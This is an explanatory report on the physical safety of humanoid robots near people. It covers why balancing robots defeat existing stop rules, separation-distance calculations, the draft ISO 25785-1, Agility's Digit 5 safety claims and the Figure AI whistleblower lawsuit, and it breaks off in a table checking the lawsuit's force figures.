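# Humanoid robot safety near people: makers' claims, emerging standards and catastrophic AI risk

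## Why existing robot safety rules do not fit a robot that must balance

A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and two legs, built to work in places designed for people. The shape is attractive because factories, warehouses and homes already have stairs, aisles and shelves at human scale, so nobody has to rebuild them. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the final report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) counted more than 160 models from over 120 companies. The average model stands 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, and all but two makers cover theirs in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

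Humanoids that walk on two legs, unlike those that roll on wheels, are dynamically stable robots, meaning they stay upright only through continuous active control and may fall if they lose power. Assembly arms and warehouse carts stay where they are when their motors shut off, and the safety rules for industrial robots are based on that fact. Makers of humanoids say their machines can work beside people without barriers, or soon will be able to. But the first international safety standard for robots that must balance, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft, so companies such as Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, have to borrow from standards for other machines.

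### How engineers keep robots from hurting people

Machine safety work starts with a risk assessment, in which engineers list the ways the machine could hurt someone, judge how bad and how likely each one is, and reduce the worst. They change the design first, then add guards and automatic stops, and use warnings and training for the risks that remain. For a factory arm, the usual result is a workcell, a fenced or otherwise separated area that people do not enter while the robot is running. If one side has to stay open, a light curtain can cover it. Anyone who breaks its beams triggers a protective stop, which is an automatic halt. A person can also trigger an emergency stop, usually with a button, but standards treat this as a supplement to other safeguards.

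Without a fence, engineers have two main options. They can maintain a separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still become safe before it and a person meet. Or they can allow contact and limit how hard the robot may hit or squeeze. International standards have used the term "collaborative operation" for both, and also for robots that stop while a person is close or that a person guides by hand. Here it means only work in which a robot and a person share a task closely enough that contact may occur and must be harmless.

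Either way, somebody has to show that the stop will work. Functional safety is the discipline of showing that safety functions like this one will work with a stated reliability. In machinery, they are rated from performance level a to level e by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, requires level d for the most critical functions, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

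Engineers calculate such figures from the failure rates of familiar parts. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study from Siemens, uses as its reference an emergency stop made of a button, a safety controller and two contactors, which are heavy switches that cut the motors' power. The contactors account for about 1.45 of the system's roughly 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours.

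The contact limits come instead from experiments on pain. IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute, began with injury data from the literature, according to its *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. It then worked with the University of Mainz to map the pain threshold, the force or pressure at which contact begins to hurt, across the body. They slowly pressed a small angular plunger against different body parts. Depending on the risk, designers set the limit at that threshold or at the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a small bruise. Later pendulum tests measured blunt and semi-sharp blows to check values that were based partly on estimates.

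ISO/TS 15066, ISO's 2016 specification for collaborative robots, sets separate limits for quasi-static contact, in which the robot presses or traps a body part, and transient contact, a brief blow. Work began in June 2025 on a successor for these thresholds, ISO's *Collaborative Safety*. (Figure AI denies the allegations in a 2025 lawsuit by its former head of product safety, some of which involve impact tests.) All of this research concerns part of a machine hitting or pressing one region of the body, and nobody has worked out equivalent limits for a whole robot falling on someone.

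### What each standard leaves out

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 is far more explicit than the 2011 edition. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports more than 20 required safety functions, up from just a few. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the robot itself, while ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers its integration into an application or cell and now includes most of TS 15066. The new edition drops the term "collaborative operation" on the ground that only an application can be collaborative. This correction is sensible because the same arm may be harmless when holding an empty plastic tote and dangerous when holding a knife.

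A humanoid can count as an industrial robot under Part 1, because the definition includes manipulators on a mobile platform. But the scope excludes places open to the public, and it also excludes hazards from the platform's mobility, so in effect the standard doesn't cover a humanoid's legs.

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including the autonomous carts common in warehouses. These brake to a stop and stay upright with their motors off, so Ding and colleagues group them with factory arms. ANSI R15.08, the American standard for industrial mobile robots, comes closer to fitting humanoids. According to Prather and Keller's report, it is the only standard whose scope does not exclude legged robots, and a walking humanoid with arms could fit its "Type C", a mobile base with a manipulator. The standard requires stable operation during travel, but its stability checks cover only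 the risk that a load tips the base over because it is too heavy or too far out.

ISO 13482 covers robots in homes, shops and care facilities. The current edition, published in 2014, calls for designs that minimise overturning and falling, and uses wheelchair tests as its reference. A second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, became a final draft in July 2025, and ISO's catalogue still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. It will cover commercial as well as personal service robots and set conditions for physical contact, but it excludes industrial and medical uses. A humanoid that moves from a stockroom to the shop floor therefore comes under a different standard, and neither standard includes a test of whether it can keep its balance.

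### When the safe state is a fall

A conventional machine becomes safe when it loses power and stays safe without doing anything further, but a biped that loses power in mid-stride falls over. Ding and colleagues call this problem the "fail-passive gap". Electrical standards call the immediate removal of power a category 0 stop. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on.

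The Siemens team put a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, in a cell with a light curtain and had the safety controller command a balanced stand. They tentatively liken this to a category 1 stop, but the robot needs power to balance for as long as it stands, which looks more like category 2. The rules for emergency stops allow only categories 0 and 1. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for everything up to the stop command, but the balancing software and the ordinary computer it runs on have no calculated rate, so the whole chain has none.

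A 70 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor has about 620 joules of potential energy (mass × gravity × height, or 70 × 9.81 × 0.9). The same robot walking at 1 m/s has only 35 joules of kinetic energy, so slowing it down, the usual precaution with mobile machines, barely reduces the energy a fall can release. Not all 620 joules would reach a person, since the joints, shell and floor absorb some.

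ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft on contact with moving machine parts in general, limits its lowest class of impact to 0.18 joules per square centimetre. To stay within that limit, 620 joules would have to be spread over about 3,400 square centimetres, a square nearly 60 cm on each side. The machine's weight is still a hazard after the impact, and Prather and Keller's report mentions toddlers, pets and elderly people trapped under a slumped machine.

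A controlled stop avoids this only if the robot can make one at that moment. It can halt quickly with both feet down, but in mid-step it has to place the raised foot first, and braking too hard can tip it over. According to *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), forcing the robot to stop upright during a fast run, a sharp turn or a moment with both feet off the ground can be worse than a controlled fall.

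Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, turn this into a definition. For a robot in state x when the stop comes, they define

V(x) is the probability that the robot reaches a stable stance within a set time without falling, having a forbidden collision or exceeding a joint limit.

A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is above a chosen threshold. To estimate V, the team recorded a Unitree G1 taking objects from a conveyor cart and carrying them away. They replayed the recorded states in simulation, triggered a stop in each and noted the outcome. They then trained a neural network to predict the outcome, so that a robot could stop before it entered a state from which it could not stop safely.

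On five held-out runs of the physical robot, the network correctly identified 94.1% of the unstoppable states but only 70.0% of the stoppable ones, so a robot that relied on it would often halt unnecessarily. In simulation, raising the floor's friction cut accuracy on unstoppable states from 88.8% to 74.7%, because a robot braking on such a floor can trip over its own feet. Most failures in the simulated task were the arms hitting something while the feet stood still, so the network learned less about falling than its purpose suggests.

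Sun and colleagues reached accuracy above 99% in simulation at a stricter setting, and they argue that this satisfies Safety Integrity Level 2, a grade on a parallel reliability scale. This does not follow, because those grades describe how often a safety function fails in service, while the accuracy figure is the share of simulated states that a network classifies correctly on one task. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the network, accept that such a monitor cannot support a certifiable claim by itself.

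### How much room a stop needs

Stopping time feeds directly into how far away people must be. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, gives the minimum distance between a light curtain and the hazard behind it as

S = K × T + C

K is a person's approach speed, fixed at 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand. T is the total time from detection until the machine is safe. C allows for how far a body part can get through the curtain before the beams detect it. It equals 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain can detect. A curtain that detects 30 mm objects therefore adds 128 mm.

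For a fixed machine, T is well characterised. For the Unitree G1, Ding and colleagues had to measure it, and found that the robot alone took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. They put the worst case for the full chain at about 1.1 seconds, assuming the ordinary wireless delay. With the longest delay the system tolerates before it stops the robot automatically, the total is nearer 1.3 seconds. A walking person covers almost 1.8 m in 1.1 seconds, which is more than the shorter side of the 3 m by 1.5 m test cell.

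The formula also treats the hazard as standing still. A humanoid may be walking towards the person, and then the two movements add up:

S = v_p × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s + C

Here v_p is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the time the robot takes to react, t_s the time it then takes to become safe, and d_s the distance it travels in that time. The values in the following example are invented but plausible. The person approaches at 1.6 m/s, and the robot walks at 1 m/s and reacts in 0.2 seconds. It then either stops on its feet, taking 0.3 seconds and travelling 0.15 m, or lowers itself to the floor, taking 1.5 seconds and travelling 0.5 m.

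| Contribution to the gap | Stops on its feet | Lowers itself |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach, v_p × (t_r + t_s) | 0.80 m | 2.72 m |
| Robot's travel while reacting, v_r × t_r | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Robot's travel while stopping, d_s | 0.15 m | 0.50 m |
| Gap needed, before C and other margins | 1.15 m | 3.42 m |

A stop that ends with the robot in a position it cannot fall from needs three times the room of a quick stop, which leaves the robot upright and still able to topple. To allow for a fall, Prather and Keller sketch in their report a zone whose radius equals the robot's height, extended in the direction of travel. For an average humanoid, this adds 1.63 m and brings the quick stop's gap to 2.78 m, before any allowance for sensor error. In a narrow aisle, either distance could keep the robot stationary for much of the day.

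### The IEEE study group's roadmap

The IEEE Humanoid Study Group, led by Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International, formed in June 2024 to work out which standards humanoids would need. Oitzman (2025) reported in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* that more than 60 people, including industry leaders, academic researchers and regulators, spent over a year interviewing vendors and end users and arguing over drafts. The group's final report of September 2025 is a roadmap for the organisations that write standards, and it sets no requirements for makers to comply with.

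The group declined to define "humanoid" because every definition it considered was too narrow or too loose to be useful. It recommends classifying all robots by what they can physically do, how they behave and where they work. One of its sample scales, which would give a buyer more information than the word "humanoid", ranks what a robot does at an emergency stop or power failure. At level 0 it simply loses power. At level 1 it applies brakes, at level 2 it curls up to endanger a smaller area, and at level 3 it checks its surroundings and moves to a safe state. At level 4 it always works so that a sudden collapse would miss anyone nearby.

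The group considers stability the main barrier to robots sharing space with people. A balancing robot cannot meet rules that require designers to prevent hazards from instability; designers can only reduce the risk and assess what remains. The group also doubts that failures per hour are the right measure. That measure suits parts that wear out, such as contactors, but a robot can fall with every component working, because the floor is wet or someone bumps into it. Car makers have faced the same problem with automated driving, and the group points to their standard for it, ISO 21448, as a model.

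The group asks for standard tests and outlines six:

- holding a pose on flat, sloped and uneven surfaces under pushes and pulls
- walking over varied ground and around obstacles
- carrying loads of different weight and shape
- handling objects while resisting the forces involved
- recovering to a safe state after a deliberate destabilisation or a fall
- physical interaction with a person, such as handing something over

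Each comes with suggested measurements, such as the largest push the robot withstands or the impact forces in a fall, but no pass mark. The group concedes that nobody has shown that doing well in such tests predicts doing well at work.

The findings on human-robot interaction rest on less evidence: fifty responses to an open-ended survey and twelve interviews in the United States with people who were not engineers. Respondents broadly agreed that a human shape leads people to overestimate a robot's awareness, its intelligence and how safe it is to stand near. These are opinions about how people behave, as the group did not observe anyone working around a robot. They still matter for the calculation above, because a separation distance is harder to keep if people feel comfortable stepping inside it. The chapter also notes that if the emergency stop button is on the robot's body, whoever needs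 it must approach a malfunctioning robot to press it.

Prather expected the standards to be finished 18 to 36 months after the report, between spring 2027 and autumn 2028. Oitzman concluded that companies could not safely deploy humanoids collaboratively around people before then. The group itself gave milder advice, which was to keep gaining experience with humanoids near people and not to block the technology entirely because a standard is missing.

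### Which failures, and how often

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety: avoiding collisions, softening contact, and coping with hardware faults and falls. Cybersecurity, standards, and ethical and social questions received less attention. Cybersecurity also affects physical safety, because an intruder who controls the software that keeps a robot upright also controls its safe state.

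Analysis of this kind is good at predicting which failures to expect, such as falls at power loss, failed stops in mid-step and arms that strike something on the way to a safe pose. It is worse at predicting how often they will happen. Failure rates for contactors come from long experience with identical parts, but a balance controller has no comparable history, and its performance changes with the floor, the load and software updates.

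The available trials do not fill the gap. Ding and colleagues cut communication with their robot twelve times, and it came to a balanced stand each time. At 95% confidence, twelve successes in a row rule out only a failure rate above about 22% per stop. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* reports successful stops from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states, which leaves about 6,500 failures. Those tests were run in simulation, from recorded human movements unlike those in the training data, so the percentage is weak evidence of how a robot would perform during a warehouse shift. Showing by operation alone that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours would take about three million hours without one, which is about 340 years for a single robot or one year for a fleet of 340 running day and night.

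## Agility Robotics, the draft ISO standard and the case for removing barriers

Every Digit that Agility has deployed has worked inside a workcell. The company wants its fifth model, Digit 5, unveiled on 15 September 2026, to work outside one. Agility explains its reasoning most fully in *Built for the Real World*, an essay from that summer.

### From the workcell to the home

Agility's premise is that a robot is only ever safe for certain people in a certain place. The company chose factories and warehouses first because it could check its assumptions about the building and the staff there. Experience behind barriers prepares the robot for cooperative safety, Agility's term for sharing a space with people without barriers while keeping a safe distance from them. That experience should then allow the robot to work among trained employees in the back rooms of shops and hospitals, and later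 at shop counters and in homes. Agility accepts that working among the public will need far more advanced technology and much stronger evidence.

Agility also has a commercial reason to move its robots out of workcells. In *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If Diez meant feet, the cells alone would take up about 2,800 square metres. Agility had revenue of about $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. It reports more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5, but they depend on contractual milestones and on the robot meeting its specifications. Agility therefore has equally strong reasons to make the robot safe and to announce early that it is.

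Cooperative safety promises less than much of the coverage suggests. It corresponds to the separation option in existing standards, not to collaborative operation, so a worker could walk down the same aisle as a cooperatively safe Digit but could not take a box from its hands. Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, described the aisle case in an undated interview, McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*. The robot has to distinguish an approaching person from a stone pillar, then power down parts of itself. Johnson called this a hard problem and added, "we have solved it". The headline of the company's launch statement, Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026), makes a weaker claim, since a company can build a robot for a purpose before showing that it achieves it.

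### How Digit 5 should keep its distance

Agility's earlier safety systems show how a precaution can create a new hazard. The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over when it lost communication with the controller. They later moved the controller on board, as a separate industrial computer that can intervene if the main software makes a bad decision. They also added a category 1 stop, so that Digit could come to a controlled halt if it lost communication. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025), the controller provides safety functions at performance level d. That rating does not by itself cover the balancing software.

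Digit 5 adds the ability to detect people nearby, using AI software fed by cameras and other sensors. An independent safety controller can respond by making the robot steer away, stop or sit down. Lights and sounds warn people when it is about to move. Jonathan Hurst, Agility's co-founder, says in MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) that these decisions are made on board, so the safety system can intervene without a cloud connection.

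Sitting down is a sensible solution to the fall problem, because a stably seated robot can switch its motors off and complete a category 1 stop. But sitting down takes more room than a quick halt, so the robot must detect people from further away.

Digit 5 is also heavy, at 129 kg, and stands about 1.81 m tall. Johnson put the previous model at about 160 pounds (73 kg) and expected its successor to be "a little bit heavier". If Digit 5's centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, a fall would release about 1,140 joules, nearly twice the figure for a 70 kg robot, and it may be carrying another 22.7 kg.

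The detection software runs on IGX Thor, an industrial computer from the chip maker Nvidia. The computer is part of Halos for Robotics, a package of safety hardware and software that Nvidia launched in June 2026. According to Nvidia, the computer contains a "safety island" with its own power, clocks and connections, which is physically separate from the processors that run the AI and can still trigger a stop if they crash. Nvidia describes it as capable of Safety Integrity Level 3, one level above what Sun and colleagues claimed for their network. "Capable" means that engineers may use the part in a system of that level, but the finished robot must still meet that level itself.

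Isolation protects against a broken computer, but a working computer can still fail to recognise a person crouching behind a pallet. Agility Robotics acknowledges this and aims to measure how often and why its AI models fail, and to monitor deployed robots for conditions that nobody anticipated. The essay gives no figure for how often the system misses a person. Agility is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification on AI in safety functions that is still in development.

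Nvidia's "outside-in" software partly addresses one kind of miss. It uses cameras fixed to the building, and a monitor flags images unlike those the model was trained on, for example because of dim lighting or steam. The system then relies on the vehicle's own safety functions instead of the fixed cameras. In Nvidia's worked example, an autonomous forklift, which stays upright when it halts, loads a trailer. The software also mutes the forklift's own safety system while the cameras show nobody in the loading area. This lets the forklift work faster, but a person the cameras miss is then protected by neither system.

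Agility is taking its own outside-in approach with FORT Robotics, a maker of safety controls. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that a supervisor carries and can use to stop a robot at once, along with other equipment that gives the robot information its own sensors can't provide. The pendant solves the problem that the IEEE group raised about buttons on the robot's body, but somebody still has to notice the danger in time.

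Nvidia also runs a laboratory that is inspecting Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity. An outside accreditation body has approved the laboratory, and Agility must then obtain final certification from an independent agency, though the agency need not re-examine Nvidia's platform from scratch. Nvidia supplies that platform and, according to *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger* (Demaitre, 2026), is an investor in Agility. The independent certificate will therefore be much stronger evidence than Nvidia's own.

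### Light and soft bodies

Other makers focus more on making contact less harmful. 1X says its home robot, NEO, weighs about 30 kg, and it builds the body around a soft polymer lattice. Figure covers parts of its Figure 03 in foam and textiles, though how dangerous its robots are to people is disputed in the lawsuit by its former head of product safety.

This approach suits homes, where people hand things to a robot, squeeze past it and let children near it, so nobody can maintain a separation distance for long. A soft, light body also helps protect people when the sensors fail. A 30 kg robot with its centre of mass at the same 0.9 m would release about 265 joules in a fall, less than a quarter of Digit 5's figure. That is still a lot of energy, and padding doesn't protect people from a hot pan in the robot's hand. A light robot also tips more easily when it holds a load at arm's length,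 which matters more in a warehouse.

Detection can prevent contact altogether, but when it fails, the robot hits the person with its full weight. A robot can use both detection and padding, and padding helps a heavy robot that relies on detection more than it helps a light one.

### What ISO 25785-1 will cover

Agility proposed the international standard that would apply to Digit. The standard, ISO 25785-1 (some press reports misprint the number as 25875), is titled *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers such robots with any number of legs, wheels or arms, so a four-legged inspection robot would come under the same rules as Digit.

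The draft standard covers only industrial environments, meaning workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It excludes homes, medical uses and the public areas of shops, though a shop's stockroom might qualify, so it would cover only part of Agility's plan. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. It would therefore not cover a humanoid that a person steers remotely, even though such a robot can topple just as easily as one that steers itself.

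Part 1 covers only the robot. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integrating it into a workplace. Part 2 will matter at least as much to the people working there, because the danger depends on what the robot carries, how wide the aisles are and who uses them. A maker could comply fully with Part 1 before ISO has written the rules for installing its robot.

An ISO standard starts as a proposal, and a group of experts writes a working draft. The next version, the committee draft, goes to the committee's national members for comment. After revisions it becomes a draft international standard, which all of ISO's national members can vote on for twelve weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. A final draft may then go to one more vote, which ISO can skip if the draft needed no technical changes after the earlier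 vote.

In June 2026 ISO's catalogue listed 25785-1 at stage 30.20, meaning consultation on the committee draft had begun. At least one full international vote remained. In July 2025 Automation World reported that the standard would likely be completed within four years, or by mid-2029, which is later than Prather expected. Agility plans to make Digit 5 generally available from the end of 2027, so customers may well have the robot before the standard is finished.

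Europe is preparing to adopt the same text. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* dates the start of the European project to 9 January 2026. A new EU machinery regulation replaces the current directive in early 2027, around the time Agility plans to expand in Europe. If the European Commission formally recognises the finished standard, makers that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Until then, they have to argue from their own risk assessments that they meet those requirements.

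### Makers as authors of the rules

Agility says it contributes to and leads projects in the ISO working group and in the American committee preparing a companion report. Nvidia also contributes to the ISO draft. In his March 2026 *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*, Agility's co-founder Damion Shelton told US senators that starting in controlled workplaces had let Agility and "partners like Boston Dynamics" develop "responsible, industry-led safety standards". He also said the industry owed the public "a solid safety argument backed by data".

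There are good reasons for makers to help draft the standard. Few people outside these companies have spent thousands of hours watching bipedal robots fail, and some hazards, such as falls after a lost connection, became apparent only when the robots were in use. Rules written without that experience could set requirements that no balancing robot can meet, as existing rules do. Rival companies also have to agree on the text, so no single maker can write the standard around its own design.

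The worry is that the standard's drafters will also sell the robots it covers. They have to decide how hard a push a robot must withstand and how often it may fail to detect a person, and makers will know which values their own products can meet. Makers might not always want lenient rules, because an established company can gain from strict requirements that keep cheaper rivals out. Shelton followed the call for standards with a warning about low-priced Chinese humanoids.

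National votes offer some protection against makers' influence, although makers' staff often sit on national committees too. The contact limits for factory robots have a more independent basis, because they rest on research by IFA, an institute run by the insurers that pay for workers' injuries. Equivalent research on falls, with published results, would do more to address concerns about makers' influence than changing who chairs the meetings.

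China will have a large influence in practice. Koetsier reported in autumn 2026 that humanoid shipments had jumped 432% and that China had 95% of the market. China's industry ministry set up a standards committee for humanoids in 2025, with founders of the robot makers Unitree and AgiBot among the vice-chairs, so makers may be writing their own rules there too. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a buyer requires them, so a good standard led by American companies could have no effect on most of the world's humanoids. Shelton also cited security research showing that an attacker could remotely take over a Chinese humanoid sold in the US for less than $20,000. The concern is legitimate, even though Agility competes with such machines.

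### What the record covers

The target date for barrier-free work has moved several times. In March 2026, Agility was "on track" to deliver the first cooperatively safe humanoid that year. In August, Ticong (2026) reported in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* that early units were due to reach customers in December 2026. When the robot launched a month later, Koetsier (2026) reported in *Agility Launches Digit 5* that early access was planned for mid-2027 and wider availability for late 2027. By November, the targets were the first half of 2027 for early access and the end of the year for general availability.

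The delay fits poorly with Johnson's statement that Agility had already solved the problem. In November, MoveTheNeedle.news still described cooperative safety as a development goal. The logistics company GXO will open its next two Digit sites in early 2027 with the older Digit 4 and switch to Digit 5 later. The delay does not show that the robot is dangerous, and a careful company would wait until the safety system was ready.

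Agility also cites an approval by a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory, a private laboratory that the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, accepts as competent to test products. According to Agility Robotics' *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work*, the approval applied to Digit on a customer's production line and followed on-site checks for mechanical, shock and interaction hazards. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) dates the inspection to November 2025. Few humanoid makers can point to any such outside scrutiny, but the approval covered an earlier model in an installation with barriers, so it does not show whether Digit 5 can detect a person and stop in time.

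The operating record has a similar limit. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation "through commitments across" nine customer facilities. Demaitre gave both figures in June 2026, and the reported total was still "more than 65,000" in November. The hours show that Digit can do paid work for long periods, which many humanoids have yet to do. But the total comes without a count of falls or failed stops, which would be most useful for judging risk.

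Even if Digit had worked 65,000 hours without a dangerous failure, that would rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 22,000 hours. Performance level d requires a rate more than 40 times lower. A warehouse with Diez's 150 robots, each working the 20 hours a day that Agility plans, would reach 22,000 hours in just over a week.

More hours of operation behind barriers would not show whether Digit is safe near people, because the earlier robots could not detect people and the barriers kept people away from them. When a Digit fell in its cell, it damaged itself and perhaps a tote. Digit 5 also has redesigned legs and a much heavier body, so even the earlier robots' record of falls would apply to it only in part.

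Demonstrations add little evidence that a robot is safe. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit argues that trust should come from evidence that a maker learns from failures in the field. iMerit has a commercial interest in that view, but the company is right that a polished video shows a robot only in conditions its maker chose.

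Early access to Digit 5 in 2027 should produce the first customer records of the robot working near people without a barrier. Ticong reported that Agility would gather operational and safety data before deploying the robot more widely, so the first customers' staff would be part of the test. To judge the results, outsiders would need to know how often the robot failed to detect someone, how often it fell, and how close the nearest person was each time.

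## The lawsuit by Figure AI's former head of product safety

Makers publish little about how their robots fail, so a dispute between a maker and its safety chief can reveal details that outsiders would not otherwise see. Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a California company that builds humanoids and wants to put them in homes. Figure dismissed him in September 2025. He alleges that it was for warning that the robots could badly injure people. Figure says that he performed poorly and that his claims are false.

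### From hiring to dismissal

Gruendel had more than 20 years' experience in robot safety, some of it at Amazon. According to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), Figure told him safety was a top priority when it offered him the job in August 2024, and he officially started on 7 October. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, which quotes the complaint at length, reports that Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, and chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved his first safety roadmap. Gruendel alleges that they also told him they disliked written product requirements. If so, he had reason to worry, because engineers can't show that a stop function is reliable enough without written requirements for what it must do and how reliably.

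In January 2025 Figure announced a safety centre, the Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety. Early that year Adcock said the company would speed up its move into homes because of progress on Helix, the AI model that turns what the robot sees and hears into movement. He asked Gruendel what it would take. Gruendel says he wrote a second roadmap, for homes, held a meeting about it that Adcock skipped, then sent Adcock a shorter version and got no reply. According to Pascal's *The Perils of Accelerationism*, a ChatGPT-written summary of the complaint, Gruendel recommended that the robot detect people, classify objects, and slow down or stop when someone was near.

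Gruendel ran impact tests on the Figure 02 robot in July 2025. He says a vice-president praised his work the next day and told him he was getting a raise of $10,000 a year. He then wrote to Adcock that the robot could cause "severe permanent injury on humans", and told Edelberg that the company had to move staff away from the robots immediately. He alleges that his authority shrank from mid-August. On 2 September the same vice-president dismissed him, citing a "change in business direction". He sued in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 21 November, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reported.

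Figure may point to a LinkedIn post that Gruendel wrote on 30 June, while he still worked there. In it he praised the company's "safety-forward approach" and said it had designed what it believed was the safest lithium-ion battery in any humanoid. The post is only slightly awkward for him, because it was about the battery, he wrote it before the impact tests, and employees seldom criticise their employer in public.

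### Near misses and missing procedures

Gruendel describes two near misses. In one, a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator beside an employee, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (about 6 mm) deep in the stainless-steel door. In the other, a robot came within two feet (61 cm) of kicking someone in the head.

The gash is weak evidence of how much force the robot used, because refrigerator doors are usually thin sheet metal over foam, and a hard edge can cut one without much force. The distances are more informative. A robot's foot moving at 2 m/s would cover 61 cm in about 0.3 seconds, the shortest stopping time the Siemens team measured on the much smaller Unitree G1. If the employees were as close as Gruendel says, even a good automatic stop might have come too late.

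Gruendel says that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. The only other person responsible for worker safety was a contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing. Employees worked close to the robots without barriers or training, and he came to believe that near misses were going unrecorded. His weekly safety meetings with Adcock eventually became quarterly, according to McCormack Law Firm's *California Engineer at Figure AI Claims He Was Fired in Retaliation*. (The firm has no part in the case.)

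These allegations should be among the easier ones to check. If Figure had risk assessments and incident reports in October 2024, it can produce them with their dates. If it didn't, nobody can work out how often its robots malfunctioned, because that would require knowing the hours of operation and any incidents people forgot, as well as the two they remembered. A lack of recorded injuries would also mean little, since the company would have had no system for recording them.

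### The emergency stop and the investors' safety plan

Gruendel wanted an emergency stop button for the robots in Figure's workplace. He alleges that the company first cooperated and then dropped the work, including a project to certify the stop. An uncertified button may still work, but nobody outside the project has checked how often it would fail. The existing rules for emergency stops fit balancing robots badly, which could be a technical reason to hesitate, but Figure has not publicly given that reason. Gruendel also alleges that the company removed a physical safety feature because Edelberg disliked its appearance. The press accounts do not identify the feature, so it is hard to tell how much protection it gave.

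The allegation about investors could be the most damaging to the company. Gruendel says Figure showed prospective investors a detailed safety plan, which they liked, and that Edelberg then substantially weakened it. Gruendel told the company's leaders that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent".

Accounts differ on whether executives weakened the plan before or after investors committed. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that executives "gutted" it to speed up deployment and secure funding, which suggests that they did so before. McCormack Law Firm and Kalil put the change afterwards, as does Gizmodo, whose account is closest to the complaint. The order matters because investors who put in money on the strength of the original plan might have a good deal to complain about, while those who saw only the weaker version would have little.

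Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired after warning*, places the funding round that valued Figure at $39 billion two months before the lawsuit, and so after Gruendel's dismissal. He could have objected to a change made after the investors committed only if they had committed some weeks before the round's reported date. This is quite possible, because companies often announce a round after securing the money. Gruendel is not suing for fraud, however, so the court may never need to decide whether anyone misled the investors.

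### Checking the force figures

Gruendel says the robot moved at "super-human speed" in the July tests and hit with a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". He also calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. If both statements describe the same blow, each limits what the other can mean. Let F be the force of the blow, P the pain threshold and B the force that breaks a skull:

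F = 20 × P and F > 2 × B, so B < 10 × P

If "twenty times" is exact, the fracture force Gruendel used must have been less than ten times the pain threshold he used. Kalil writes "more than 20x", which would raise that limit in proportion.

Pascal's summary says the pain threshold came from ISO/TS 15066, the specification for collaborative robots. ChatGPT is not a reliable source on a court filing, but a robot safety engineer would be expected to use this specification. According to Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, it divides the body into 29 parts rather than setting a single threshold. It sets limits for steady pressure at the onset of pain and multiplies them by a scaling factor for brief impacts, which is two for most of the body. For the skull and forehead, the specification allows 130 newtons of steady force and gives no limit for brief impacts.

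The table shows what Gruendel's two statements would imply for three of the limits he could have used.

| Limit used as the pain threshold | Force of a blow 20 times as hard | Skull must fracture below |
|---|---|---|
| Steady force on the skull, 130 N | 2,600 N | 1,300 N |
| Brief blow to the chest, 280 N | 5,600 N | 2,800 N |
| Brief blow to the thigh, 440 N | 8,800 N | 4,400 N |

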